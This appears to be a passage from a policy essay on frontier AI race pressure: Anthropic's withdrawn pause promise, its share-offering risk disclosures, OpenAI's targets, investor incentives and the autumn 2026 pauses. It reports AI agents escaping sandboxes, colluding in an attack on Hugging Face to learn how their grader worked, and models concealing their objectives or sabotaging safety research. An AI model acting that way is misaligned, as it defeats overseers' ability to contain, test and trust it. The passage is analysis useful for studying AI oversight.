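### Race pressure or honest difficulty

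Much of the record is consistent with Anthropic judging honestly something that was hard to measure. Models reached the maximum scores on tests, the best index lagged behind the research, and METR's own team members still disagreed with one another after eleven weeks of access to the internal data. People with no stake in Anthropic's answer made larger errors. Mowshowitz notes that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that Anthropic had already put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report.

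Anthropic also did things that a company determined to hide an acceleration would avoid. It invited METR in, gave the group more access than the group had expected, and let it publish its criticism. Anthropic then declared the threshold met, although it could still have cited the uncertainty as a reason to wait.

The case for race pressure is that the errors leaned the same way. In February the survey's wording and follow-up both favoured the answer that required less of the company. In August the public report sounded more reassuring than the private one. Honest mistakes should lean both ways, though two reports are too few to establish a pattern. A desire to release the model, or a belief that it was not dangerous, could also explain the February survey, even if competition played no part.

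The redactions are the clearest effect of competition, because Anthropic gave competition as its reason for them. The concern is reasonable, since details of how the company speeds up its research could help others do the same and make the race faster. But the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking how close Anthropic is to losing oversight of its own research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the October filing as claiming that the business will lose to its rivals unless AI comes to build AI. If that reading is right, Anthropic has a strong interest in what it concludes about its own research speedup.

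That interest doesn't always favour a low estimate. Investors may welcome evidence that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was using the same trend to argue for an industry-wide slowdown. A company issuing a prospectus also has legal reasons to disclose risks that it might otherwise describe more gently. There is therefore only weak evidence that Anthropic gave in to pressure in its February rating or resisted it in its November determination.

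Comparing what Anthropic believed with what it published on the same date would give better evidence. The August reports allow one such comparison, and Anthropic could allow more by releasing the redacted forecasts after a year or so, when they would be less useful to rivals. If the private estimates turned out too low as often as too high, and the public ones matched them, the difficulty of measuring the speedup would explain most of the record. If the public figures were regularly lower than the private ones, or the private ones fell as a release date approached, pressure would be the better explanation, though it would take internal messages to show whether that pressure came from rivals or investors.

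Anthropic could also test its surveys by asking half of its staff the February question and the other half a neutral one that doesn't mention safeguards. The gap between the two groups would show how much the wording had influenced the result. It could then follow up with a random selection of people, whatever they had answered.

None of this would show whether race pressure had weakened the policy itself. A company can measure its speedup honestly after deciding that a high result will require it to do very little. That decision also makes it easier for the company to admit that it has crossed the threshold.

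## Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause on its own

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that the old version would have required the company to pause or slow down alone if it declared that a model had roughly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic withdrew this requirement in February 2026, about nine months before it declared that threshold met.

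### The promise and its replacement

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. The policy required stricter security and testing for more capable models. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures for their level.

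To keep this promise, Anthropic said it would test a model each time its effective compute (a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power) grew fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning while the model was still about a factor of six below the level of concern. If a test gave a warning and the next level's security wasn't ready, Anthropic would stop training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, Anthropic called the pause commitment perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

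In its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable, because accepting that excuse leads to a race to the bottom. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible.

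By May 2025 the exception was much wider. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to that month's version of the policy that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The promise therefore already depended partly on what rivals did, although a reader could easily have missed this.

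The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company's own plans are largely safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and regular reports on risk. For the industry, it recommends that once AI dramatically accelerates research, developers make a strong argument that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard alone. It notes that AI systems may by then be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, so people should consider carefully whether the AI has manipulated the evidence. A lab that met the standard would have done much of the verification it needs before deferring to AI researchers.

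The new policy still promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that reach the research-acceleration threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if it stops believing it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

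In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. The July version adds that the company "would strongly consider" doing so, which expresses an intention but doesn't require a pause.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's announcement of the new policy (2026) gives three main reasons for the change. The first is that the company's tests had not produced clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies also had ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

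Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness. Finally, a single company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the most capable models. The announcement cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have made the higher levels easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

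Anthropic also argued in the policy itself that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

None of these reasons is evidence that AI had become more trustworthy, so relaxing the requirement partly fits the warning sign of early deferral described at the start. But Anthropic kept a demanding standard as a recommendation and dropped its promise to stop if it couldn't meet such a standard. Dropping the promise makes early deferral easier, but it isn't a decision to defer.

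### Why the promise weakens as rivals catch up

A promise that binds only one company costs more to keep as its rivals catch up. In the earlier worked example, a lab could defer to its AI researchers now, which was worth 0.80 to it, or wait and verify them. If the other numbers stay the same and *q* is the lab's chance of keeping its lead, waiting is worth 0.35 + 0.6*q*. Keeping a promise to wait therefore costs:

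0.45 − 0.6*q*

If the lab has a 95% chance of keeping its lead, this loss is negative, so the lab would wait even without the promise. The loss is zero at a 75% chance, 0.15 at 50% and 0.30 at 25%.

Suppose the lab would lose trust worth 0.10 among its staff, customers and governments if it broke the promise. It would then keep the promise only if its chance of staying in the lead was above about 58%. It would wait even without a promise if that chance was above 75%, so the promise changes its behaviour only between 58% and 75%. A larger loss of trust would widen that range, but a close enough rival could still lead the lab to break the promise.

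Breaking the promise can make everyone else safer or less safe, depending on the lab's chance of keeping its lead if it waits. In this example, waiting lowers the risk of disaster when that chance is above 40%. Between 40% and 58%, the lab breaks its promise even though keeping it would have made everyone safer. Below 40%, the less careful rival would probably win if the lab waited, so the lab reduces the risk by going ahead.

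This last result depends on the rival's AI being less likely to be safe (70% in the example) than the lab's own unverified AI (80%). If both were at 80%, waiting would be safer however small the lab's chance of keeping its lead.

A lab can also avoid a burdensome promise to pause by deciding that the condition for pausing hasn't been met. Karnofsky writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities or that its safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result. But his account shows how a strict promise can lead a company to assess risks less honestly, especially if the company itself judges whether the promise applies.

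This pressure may help explain the survey of 16 staff that METR criticised, since Anthropic announced its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 two weeks before replacing the policy. But the pressure should have been weaker in that case, because crossing the entry-level researcher threshold required Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Karnofsky was describing higher thresholds that would have required a pause.

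### The case against pausing alone

Karnofsky gives the fullest defence of the change, speaking for himself rather than the company. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect those models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much. He argues that some companies not far behind would treat such a pause as an opportunity, so he rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which one side's restraint might encourage the other's.

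A pause could still warn the world, but only if other people found the evidence convincing. Karnofsky expects a long period in which a lab can show neither that its models are safe nor that they are dangerous. He thinks that if Anthropic paused then, it would look deluded, and its rivals could raise money and hire people more easily. A company that seems to be winning is also more credible when it proposes that everyone stop.

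He also argues that a promise nobody will keep does little good. He didn't believe such a policy would make any leading AI company slow down significantly on its own, so he saw little harm in admitting it. (Anthropic's voluntary delay in autumn 2026, discussed later, bears on that prediction.) Regulators might conclude from the admission that they can't leave safety to the companies, which he thinks is true. He found it much easier to get regulators to require what companies already do, and no company had made a practice of pausing.

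Karnofsky thinks people get more done with ambitious but achievable goals than with goals that seem out of reach, just as a runner may go faster chasing a personal record than chasing the world record. His best example is Anthropic's work to stop people from bypassing the safeguards that keep its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. The old policy made many teams cooperate on this goal, which they could reach. The requirements for more capable models seemed too distant to create the same urgency.

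Karnofsky can imagine circumstances that would justify a unilateral pause, but he has little confidence that anyone could define them well enough in advance to make a binding promise. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had already made such a promise.

His defence is strongest on the higher security requirements. If a company can't meet a standard in any reasonable time, a promise to pause until it does could take that company out of the race indefinitely. This is a weaker reason to drop every unconditional promise to delay. Anthropic could, for example, have promised a three-month pause before letting AI researchers assess their successors. It would have known how much time it would lose and could have planned for that.

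### The critics' reply

Many people believed the old promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, writes that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. If so, it had earned Anthropic trust, and the company kept some of that benefit after withdrawing the promise. In an earlier post, he discusses a Wall Street Journal report that attributed the change to competitive pressure, an explanation he considers oversimplified but not wrong. He also asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

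The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, describes a vicious cycle in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* in which companies loosen their safety commitments, AI development speeds up, and the faster pace gives them more reason to loosen the commitments further. Anthropic argues largely as if its rivals' pace were fixed, but they may go faster because Anthropic does. Karnofsky replies that companies would respond more to what Anthropic does than to the text of its policy. Even so, rivals that no longer expect a leading competitor to pause have less reason to prepare to pause themselves.

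Companies have also abandoned other voluntary restrictions at around the same time as one another. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their AI, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. These reversals show that a voluntary ban guarantees little, though they don't show that one company's reversal caused another's.

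The argument that another dangerous model adds little to the total risk is also weaker for AI researchers than for some other dangers. If a rival's public model already helps people make a biological weapon, a second model with the same ability may add little. But each lab's AI researchers could separately escape that lab's control. If a rival's system has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and Anthropic's has an independent 20% chance, the total risk is 44%, of which Anthropic has added 14 percentage points.

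Criticism of Anthropic reached a much wider audience on 18 November 2026, the day before its shares began trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the Center for AI Safety, declares that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse the company of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to build it first, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". According to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, the Center's announcement specifically mentions the withdrawn promise to pause. It also accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as an advantage and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

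The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to accelerate AI development, also signed.

The range of signatories shows that distrust of Anthropic was widespread, but not that they wanted it to pause alone, and the accelerationists among them presumably didn't. The word "quietly" is hard to defend, at least for the February change, because Anthropic announced it publicly and explained its reasons. The signatories fairly describe the company as racing towards something it calls dangerous. Anthropic answers that a careful company does more good at the front of the field, and the signatories don't address in their short statement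 whether a lone pause would make the world safer.

### OpenAI's promises about its rivals

OpenAI made a different kind of promise in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

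This promise addresses the fear of losing by treating a careful rival's success as acceptable. In the 2013 race model, that amounts to having no enmity towards such a rival. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and a company that wants to continue can always find a reason to doubt either. The charter's promise also doesn't apply if the rival in front is careless.

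Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

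That last condition limits how much OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response to a rival, but if the rival's safeguards are very poor, "more protective" could mean only slightly better. The clause also makes the rest of the framework easier to keep, since OpenAI doesn't have to choose between complying fully and abandoning it. OpenAI's published documents included both the charter clause and the adjustment clause in 2025, but it is uncertain whether both remained in force unchanged at the end of 2026.

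### Which promises bind a company

An unconditional promise applies whatever rivals do, while a conditional one depends on their behaviour. Either kind is enforceable only if someone outside the company can make the company keep it. The table classifies the promises in each document.

| Document | Unconditional | Conditional on rivals | Enforceable by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind, except in an extreme emergency | None | No |
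| Anthropic, May 2025 | None to pause whatever rivals do | Pause if safeguards fall behind, unless a rival's conduct leads Anthropic to lower them | No |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Publish safety goals and risk reports | Delay if clearly ahead, or if all relevant rivals have strong safeguards | No |
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | None to stop | Stop competing with a careful rival close to success, and assist it | No |
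| OpenAI framework, 2025 | None to keep safeguards fixed | Safeguards may be lowered if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | No |

Even the 2023 promise held only as long as Anthropic chose to keep it, because its board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to help oversee the company. The 2026 policy gives the trust a somewhat stronger role, since both the board and the trust must approve the risk report if Anthropic's decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are dangerous anyway. External reviewers can criticise a report in public but can't stop a model. Only laws, discussed later, could give outsiders that power over every developer.

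Anthropic's conditional promises also depend on information that rivals have good reasons to hide. To know that every competitor has strong safeguards, Anthropic would need to learn a lot about their unreleased models. Anthropic itself redacted much of METR's evidence about its research to avoid helping competitors. Karnofsky expects the promises to have little effect as written, partly because it is so hard to know what rivals are doing. In a close race between labs that can't verify one another's safeguards, Anthropic would have neither a clear lead nor strong evidence about its rivals, so neither promise would require it to delay.

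## What investors were told: Anthropic's share offering and OpenAI's dated targets

Investors in an AI company want it to stay ahead of its rivals, so they may also want it to spend less time checking its AI researchers. Before a company sells shares to the public, US law requires it to file a registration statement describing its business and its risks. Anthropic filed its statement on 26 October 2026 and a third amendment on 17 November, two days before trading began. A year earlier, OpenAI had publicly named the months by which it hoped to have an AI research intern and then a full AI researcher.

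### How far Anthropic's business depends on AI that builds AI

Anthropic acknowledged to investors that its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier AI (described in Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It said that if it can't get enough computing power, or uses it badly, it "may be unable to train models that remain competitive" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It also said that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

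Mowshowitz reads more into the filing and calls "closing the loop" Anthropic's core business plan. Anthropic used that phrase for recursive self-improvement in *When AI builds itself*, where it gave the date only as "20XX?".

The passages above support a weaker claim than his. They show that Anthropic needs the best models and that AI does a growing part of the work of building them. The company would need to close the loop only if people working with AI help could no longer match a rival that had closed it. Anthropic may well believe this, but lawyers write risk factors as conditional warnings, and a warning about falling behind doesn't show that the company plans to hand over research regardless of the risk. Even so, the weaker claim gives investors a reason to want AI to do more of the research.

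According to Mills, Anthropic also warned investors that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, and that the pace of autonomous work alone could be too fast for human reviewers. Ortutay quotes a related warning that AI's contribution to research could take progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

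In the most relevant passage, as reported by Nolan, Anthropic said that a misaligned model doing research could undermine its safety work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. Anthropic added that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". Investors who read the passage could tell that the company might one day rely on AI researchers it couldn't properly check.

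Commentators disagree about how frank the filing was. Mills calls it unusually candid, while Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic downplayed both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wanted to sound like a normal company. Risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. But listing even an unlikely risk helps protect a company from shareholder lawsuits, so the page count doesn't settle the disagreement. The warnings are also hard to translate into probabilities. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", whereas Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

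Investors had notice that safety might sometimes come before profit. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company, a public benefit corporation, must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its purpose of developing AI responsibly. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) says the filing also shows who can pause a release, and wants investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will carry out its other proposals for slowing AI development only if the whole industry joins in.

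### The cost of waiting when the computers are already on order

Anthropic has promised to spend far more on computing than it currently earns. The table combines figures from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) and AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), an investor's note that relays news reports on the filing.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
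| Revenue, third quarter of 2025 | $1.4 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion |
| Operating result, third quarter of 2026 | loss of $0.6 billion |
| Purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing | $895.4 billion |
| Part due in the 12 months after September 2026 | $69.8 billion |
| Part that Anthropic can end or that depends on conditions | $213.8 billion |

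The payments due in the first year average $5.8 billion a month, slightly more than Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter. Mills reports that some agreements require a minimum payment regardless of demand, while customers can reduce their usage fairly quickly. Failing to meet certain obligations could also trigger defaults on others.

Anthropic owes these payments whether or not it releases a model, so a delay doesn't add to them. But a delay can reduce the revenue that is supposed to cover them, and Anthropic can't cut the payments in response. If revenue would otherwise grow by $5.4 billion next quarter, as it did last quarter, and a three-month delay to a model halved that growth, Anthropic would lose $2.7 billion, or about two weeks of payments. The loss would grow if customers moved to a rival and stayed there.

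Anthropic could survive that. By Mowshowitz's account, it had about $131 billion on hand, enough to cover almost two years of payments at the first year's rate with no revenue. At the proposed price of $70 to $78 a share, selling 801 million shares would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

The later payments are harder to cover. Anthropic expects to incur nearly half of the $895.4 billion before the end of 2030, AdValorem reports. If payments follow the same schedule, they will average roughly $110 billion a year after the first twelve months. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year. It could withstand one delay of a few months, but a long pause, or a short one before every new model, would threaten the growth it needs to make these payments. It could end some of the agreements, but would then have less computing power if its rivals kept going.

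A lab that pauses capabilities research can still use its computers to test its AI researchers or serve customers. According to Rijo, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which cost much more than its multi-year contracts. Anthropic was short of computing power, so it could have used any machines freed by a research pause to replace some of these expensive rentals. The financial pressure to keep research going would be stronger if Anthropic had ordered more capacity than it could otherwise use.

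Anthropic will probably need investors again. Daniela Amodei, its president, told R&D World that training and running models has a "really big upfront cost" and that frontier companies will need access to capital. That need gives investors influence, although the voting rules give them little formal power. A company owned by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board.

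Public shareholders therefore can't vote to skip a check, but they can sell their shares, which makes raising money more expensive and reduces the value of employees' stock. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. This is about 21 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so the price depended heavily on future growth.

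### OpenAI's two dates

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the company's targets in a public livestream on 28 October 2025. OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern running on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors by September 2026, and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman said OpenAI might fail completely at these goals but was publishing them because their effects could be so large.

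He was addressing everyone, including investors, staff and rivals. A goal announced this way creates no duty to any of them, and OpenAI hadn't offered a public test for whether it had met the goal. September 2026 has passed, and it remains uncertain whether OpenAI has its "intern", a term that can be interpreted in different ways. In Anthropic's February survey, some staff had a different threshold for an entry-level researcher than the company did. OpenAI's threshold for an intern could likewise differ from other people's, even if it judged its progress in good faith.

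A full AI researcher also requires much more trust than an AI intern. People can assign an intern's tasks and check the results, so a lab can use one without deferring to it. A full researcher chooses its own questions and interprets what it finds. OpenAI could still have people check that work, but checking would limit the speed that makes an automated researcher valuable. The researcher target is therefore more likely to lead OpenAI to defer to the system before it is verified, and its date is only 18 months after the intern target.

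A company normally waits for test results before deciding that an AI researcher is reliable enough to work with less supervision. Once it has announced a date, if the tests don't support that decision in time, the company is late and somebody has to explain why. It may also have reserved computers and planned other projects around that date.

The last stage of a project is usually the easiest to cut. Suppose a lab promises an AI researcher by March and expects to finish building it the September before, which leaves six months for verification. If building takes four months longer than planned and the date stays fixed, verification gets only two months, though a harder project probably needs more testing. An AI that completes a research project also makes a better public demonstration than six months of testing that finds no sabotage.

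A lab could avoid this by promising a minimum period of testing instead of a finishing date, or by announcing in advance which evidence would justify a delay. Altman's warning that OpenAI might fail helps a little by making a missed target less embarrassing. Public dates also help governments and outside researchers know when they may need to be ready.

Anthropic's warnings to investors had no comparable date, but the company could face more serious legal consequences for misleading them, because investors can sue over false statements in a registration statement. OpenAI may face this risk too. *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public* (Ortutay and Condon, 2026) describes the two companies' offerings as an expected pair. If OpenAI goes public before March 2028, its lawyers will probably want many more qualifications around the second target than Altman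 gave, which might make the target easier to miss. But investors would also have a date to measure the company against each quarter.

### Do investors want less verification?

Investors push a lab towards early deferral only if they reward speed and don't notice or care about the checks the lab skips, and if the lab's leaders respond to what investors want.

Some evidence supports the first part. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing for the company, and prediction markets on its value fell by about 4% on the news. He attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were relatively weak and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, though he also mentions a possible seasonal dip. A weaker model can therefore affect sales within a quarter.

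Investors may have wanted Anthropic to move quickly even though its shares reportedly rose on the day it announced a delay. A share price reflects how news differs from what investors expected, so it would rise if they had feared a longer delay. The announcement may also have given them other information. For example, if they thought the delay would reduce the company's value by 1%, but learned that Anthropic probably had a more capable model than they had realised, which added 3%, the shares would rise by 2%.

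One day is also a very small sample. Analysts usually compare a share's movement with what they would have expected given the rest of the market, but by early December Anthropic had been trading for barely two weeks, too short a time to establish a baseline. The rise is evidence against a crude version of the claim, that investors punish every delay. It is little help in predicting how they would react to a fourth delay, or to one that let a rival take Anthropic's customers.

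Even selfish investors have a reason to want verification, because a serious incident could destroy the company they own. Anthropic warned that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI, Nolan reports. It also told investors that an incident at any frontier developer could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its own business. If so, even a careful lab can be harmed by a rival's mistakes, which gives each lab a reason to support common rules.

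Shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares, so they don't bear the full cost of a catastrophe. Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.4 trillion, a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage including the loss of the company, and a three-month delay for verification would cost $20 billion in lost business. The delay would benefit society if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points, but it would benefit shareholders only if it reduced that chance by more than about 1.4 points. If the reduction fell between those two figures, investors who cared only about their Anthropic shares would oppose a delay that benefited society.

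The example also shows that investors would sometimes support a delay. Reducing the risk by two percentage points would be worth $28 billion to them, more than the delay costs. Investors who own shares in many companies have even more to lose from a catastrophe, and less to lose if Anthropic's customers move to a rival whose shares they also own. The main obstacle may then be that investors can see a delay's effect on sales in the next quarterly report, but can't compare it with a reduction in risk that nobody has measured.

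The third part of the claim is the hardest to test. Anthropic's leaders can outvote public shareholders, but they have signed contracts that depend on rapid growth. Sharma's missed revenue target would provide better evidence than a day's share price. If Anthropic delayed a model while short of revenue and finished its checks despite investors' objections, its commitment to verification would have survived the pressure. A delay while it had plenty of money would test that commitment much less.

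### What customers can and can't reward

Will Rinehart, a technology policy analyst, argues that competition rewards better-aligned products. The argument is plausible for many kinds of misbehaviour. A business that lets an AI agent work on its software wants the agent to follow instructions and report honestly what it has done. If one company's agent deletes files or invents test results, the business can switch to another. Competition therefore gives the companies selling agents a commercial reason to train these habits out.

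Some of the benefit should carry over to AI researchers. A lab that teaches a model to admit when an experiment has failed can use that model in its own research as well as sell it. Customers may also find problems that the lab's tests missed, because they use the model for a much wider range of work.

But customers can only reward how a model behaves when they use it. They can't tell whether the research that cleared it for release was sound. If an AI researcher made a mistake in a safety assessment and the model behaved well anyway, customers would see the same behavior as if the assessment had been careful. Economists call something a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after using it, as when a patient can't tell whether an operation was necessary. The reliability of a lab's internal research is like a credence good, except that customers don't buy it directly.

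A model that Anthropic uses only internally, such as the one it didn't plan to release, has no customers who could complain about it or leave. It could still help build models that customers use later. If it introduced a subtle flaw into one of them, customers might eventually notice the flaw but couldn't trace it to the research.

A customer that wanted to reward careful verification would need to know which research the AI did unsupervised, how people checked it and how many mistakes they found. Outside assessments could provide some of this, but METR's heavily redacted report mainly measured how fast the research was going. Large customers could also ask for the information in their contracts. Anthropic had about 250 customers that each brought in more than $10 million over the previous year, according to Rijo. A few of them acting together might have more influence over verification than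 its public shareholders do.

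## Slowing down alone: the OpenAI and Anthropic delays of autumn 2026

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed part of its work before any rival had agreed to do the same. OpenAI acted after its AI systems escaped the environments meant to contain them. Anthropic had no incident of its own to respond to, but an attack by OpenAI's agents that summer had alarmed Anthropic's chief executive.

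### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than to steal the answers.

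That motive is worrying in an AI researcher. Stealing answers spoils one test, but an agent that learns how its grader works could use that knowledge in later tests, including tests of whether it can be trusted. In the earlier experiment, OpenAI's o3 showed a similar tendency on a small scale.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the attack as one of two reasons to slow down. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm that was just as misaligned but more capable could take over the internet. Milder incidents had already happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if the attack had happened to it.

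His other reason was how fast AI was advancing. He wrote in September that progress had been "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI had become better at building its next generation. METR's measurements inside Anthropic broadly support this account, although METR traced part of the acceleration back to late 2025, when other causes probably mattered a lot.

In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a pause because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. By 2026 he thought researchers could learn a great deal from studying current models. He wrote that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it added a year or two before models reached critical capabilities.

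### OpenAI stops twice

OpenAI first paused its frontier training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (a closed environment for running AI), according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). The company also moved resources to safety, but the improvements it made after the Hugging Face attack proved insufficient. On 26 September, *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped again the previous weekend.

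*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report published by KSL, describes the second pause. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after an internal research model briefly gained limited internet access. On 1 October, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and internal use of those models. Reuters dates the incident to 2 September, but Kahn's account puts it on 19 or 20 September. If OpenAI stopped on the 20th, the pause lasted 11 days.

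The pause ended because OpenAI had tightened its security and cut off internet access during frontier training. These changes make it harder for a model to get out, but they are not evidence that the model had become less inclined to try, so OpenAI may not have learned whether it could trust the system.

On 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Eleven days clearly weren't enough to find them all, but any large computer system has some, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI restarted too early. OpenAI stopped twice within about two months, which counts against the idea that a lab in a race never stops. But each time, it stopped after a failure that it could not dismiss as a matter of interpretation. A lab that merely lacks evidence that its AI researchers are trustworthy has no such failure to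 force it to stop.

### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic announced its own measures on 30 November, in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They apply to different stages of a model's life cycle, though some coverage treated them as one. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first large stage of training, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, incorrectly links the delay to the model's release.

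| What Anthropic held back | Until when |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next generation of models | January instead of November, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its safety and security progress |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous uses, have improved |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls |
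| Use of each new frontier model for capabilities research | 14 days after training |

The main purposes of the pretraining delay were to protect the next model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had caused the delay.

In the preceding months, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely from the teams that train and run its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were now following them. These moves could matter more than any of the dates. As AI does more of the capabilities research, losing a hundred people slows that research less, while the same people can add a lot to human checking.

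Only the last two measures in the table limit what Anthropic's AI researchers may do. The hold on releases protects the public from misuse, but an unreleased model may still speed up research inside the company.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up, because they don't know whether it would otherwise have been ready to start pretraining in November. Evaluators inside the company might know. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and Accenture have staff there with "employee-like access" to its models.

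### Which uses the waiting period forbids

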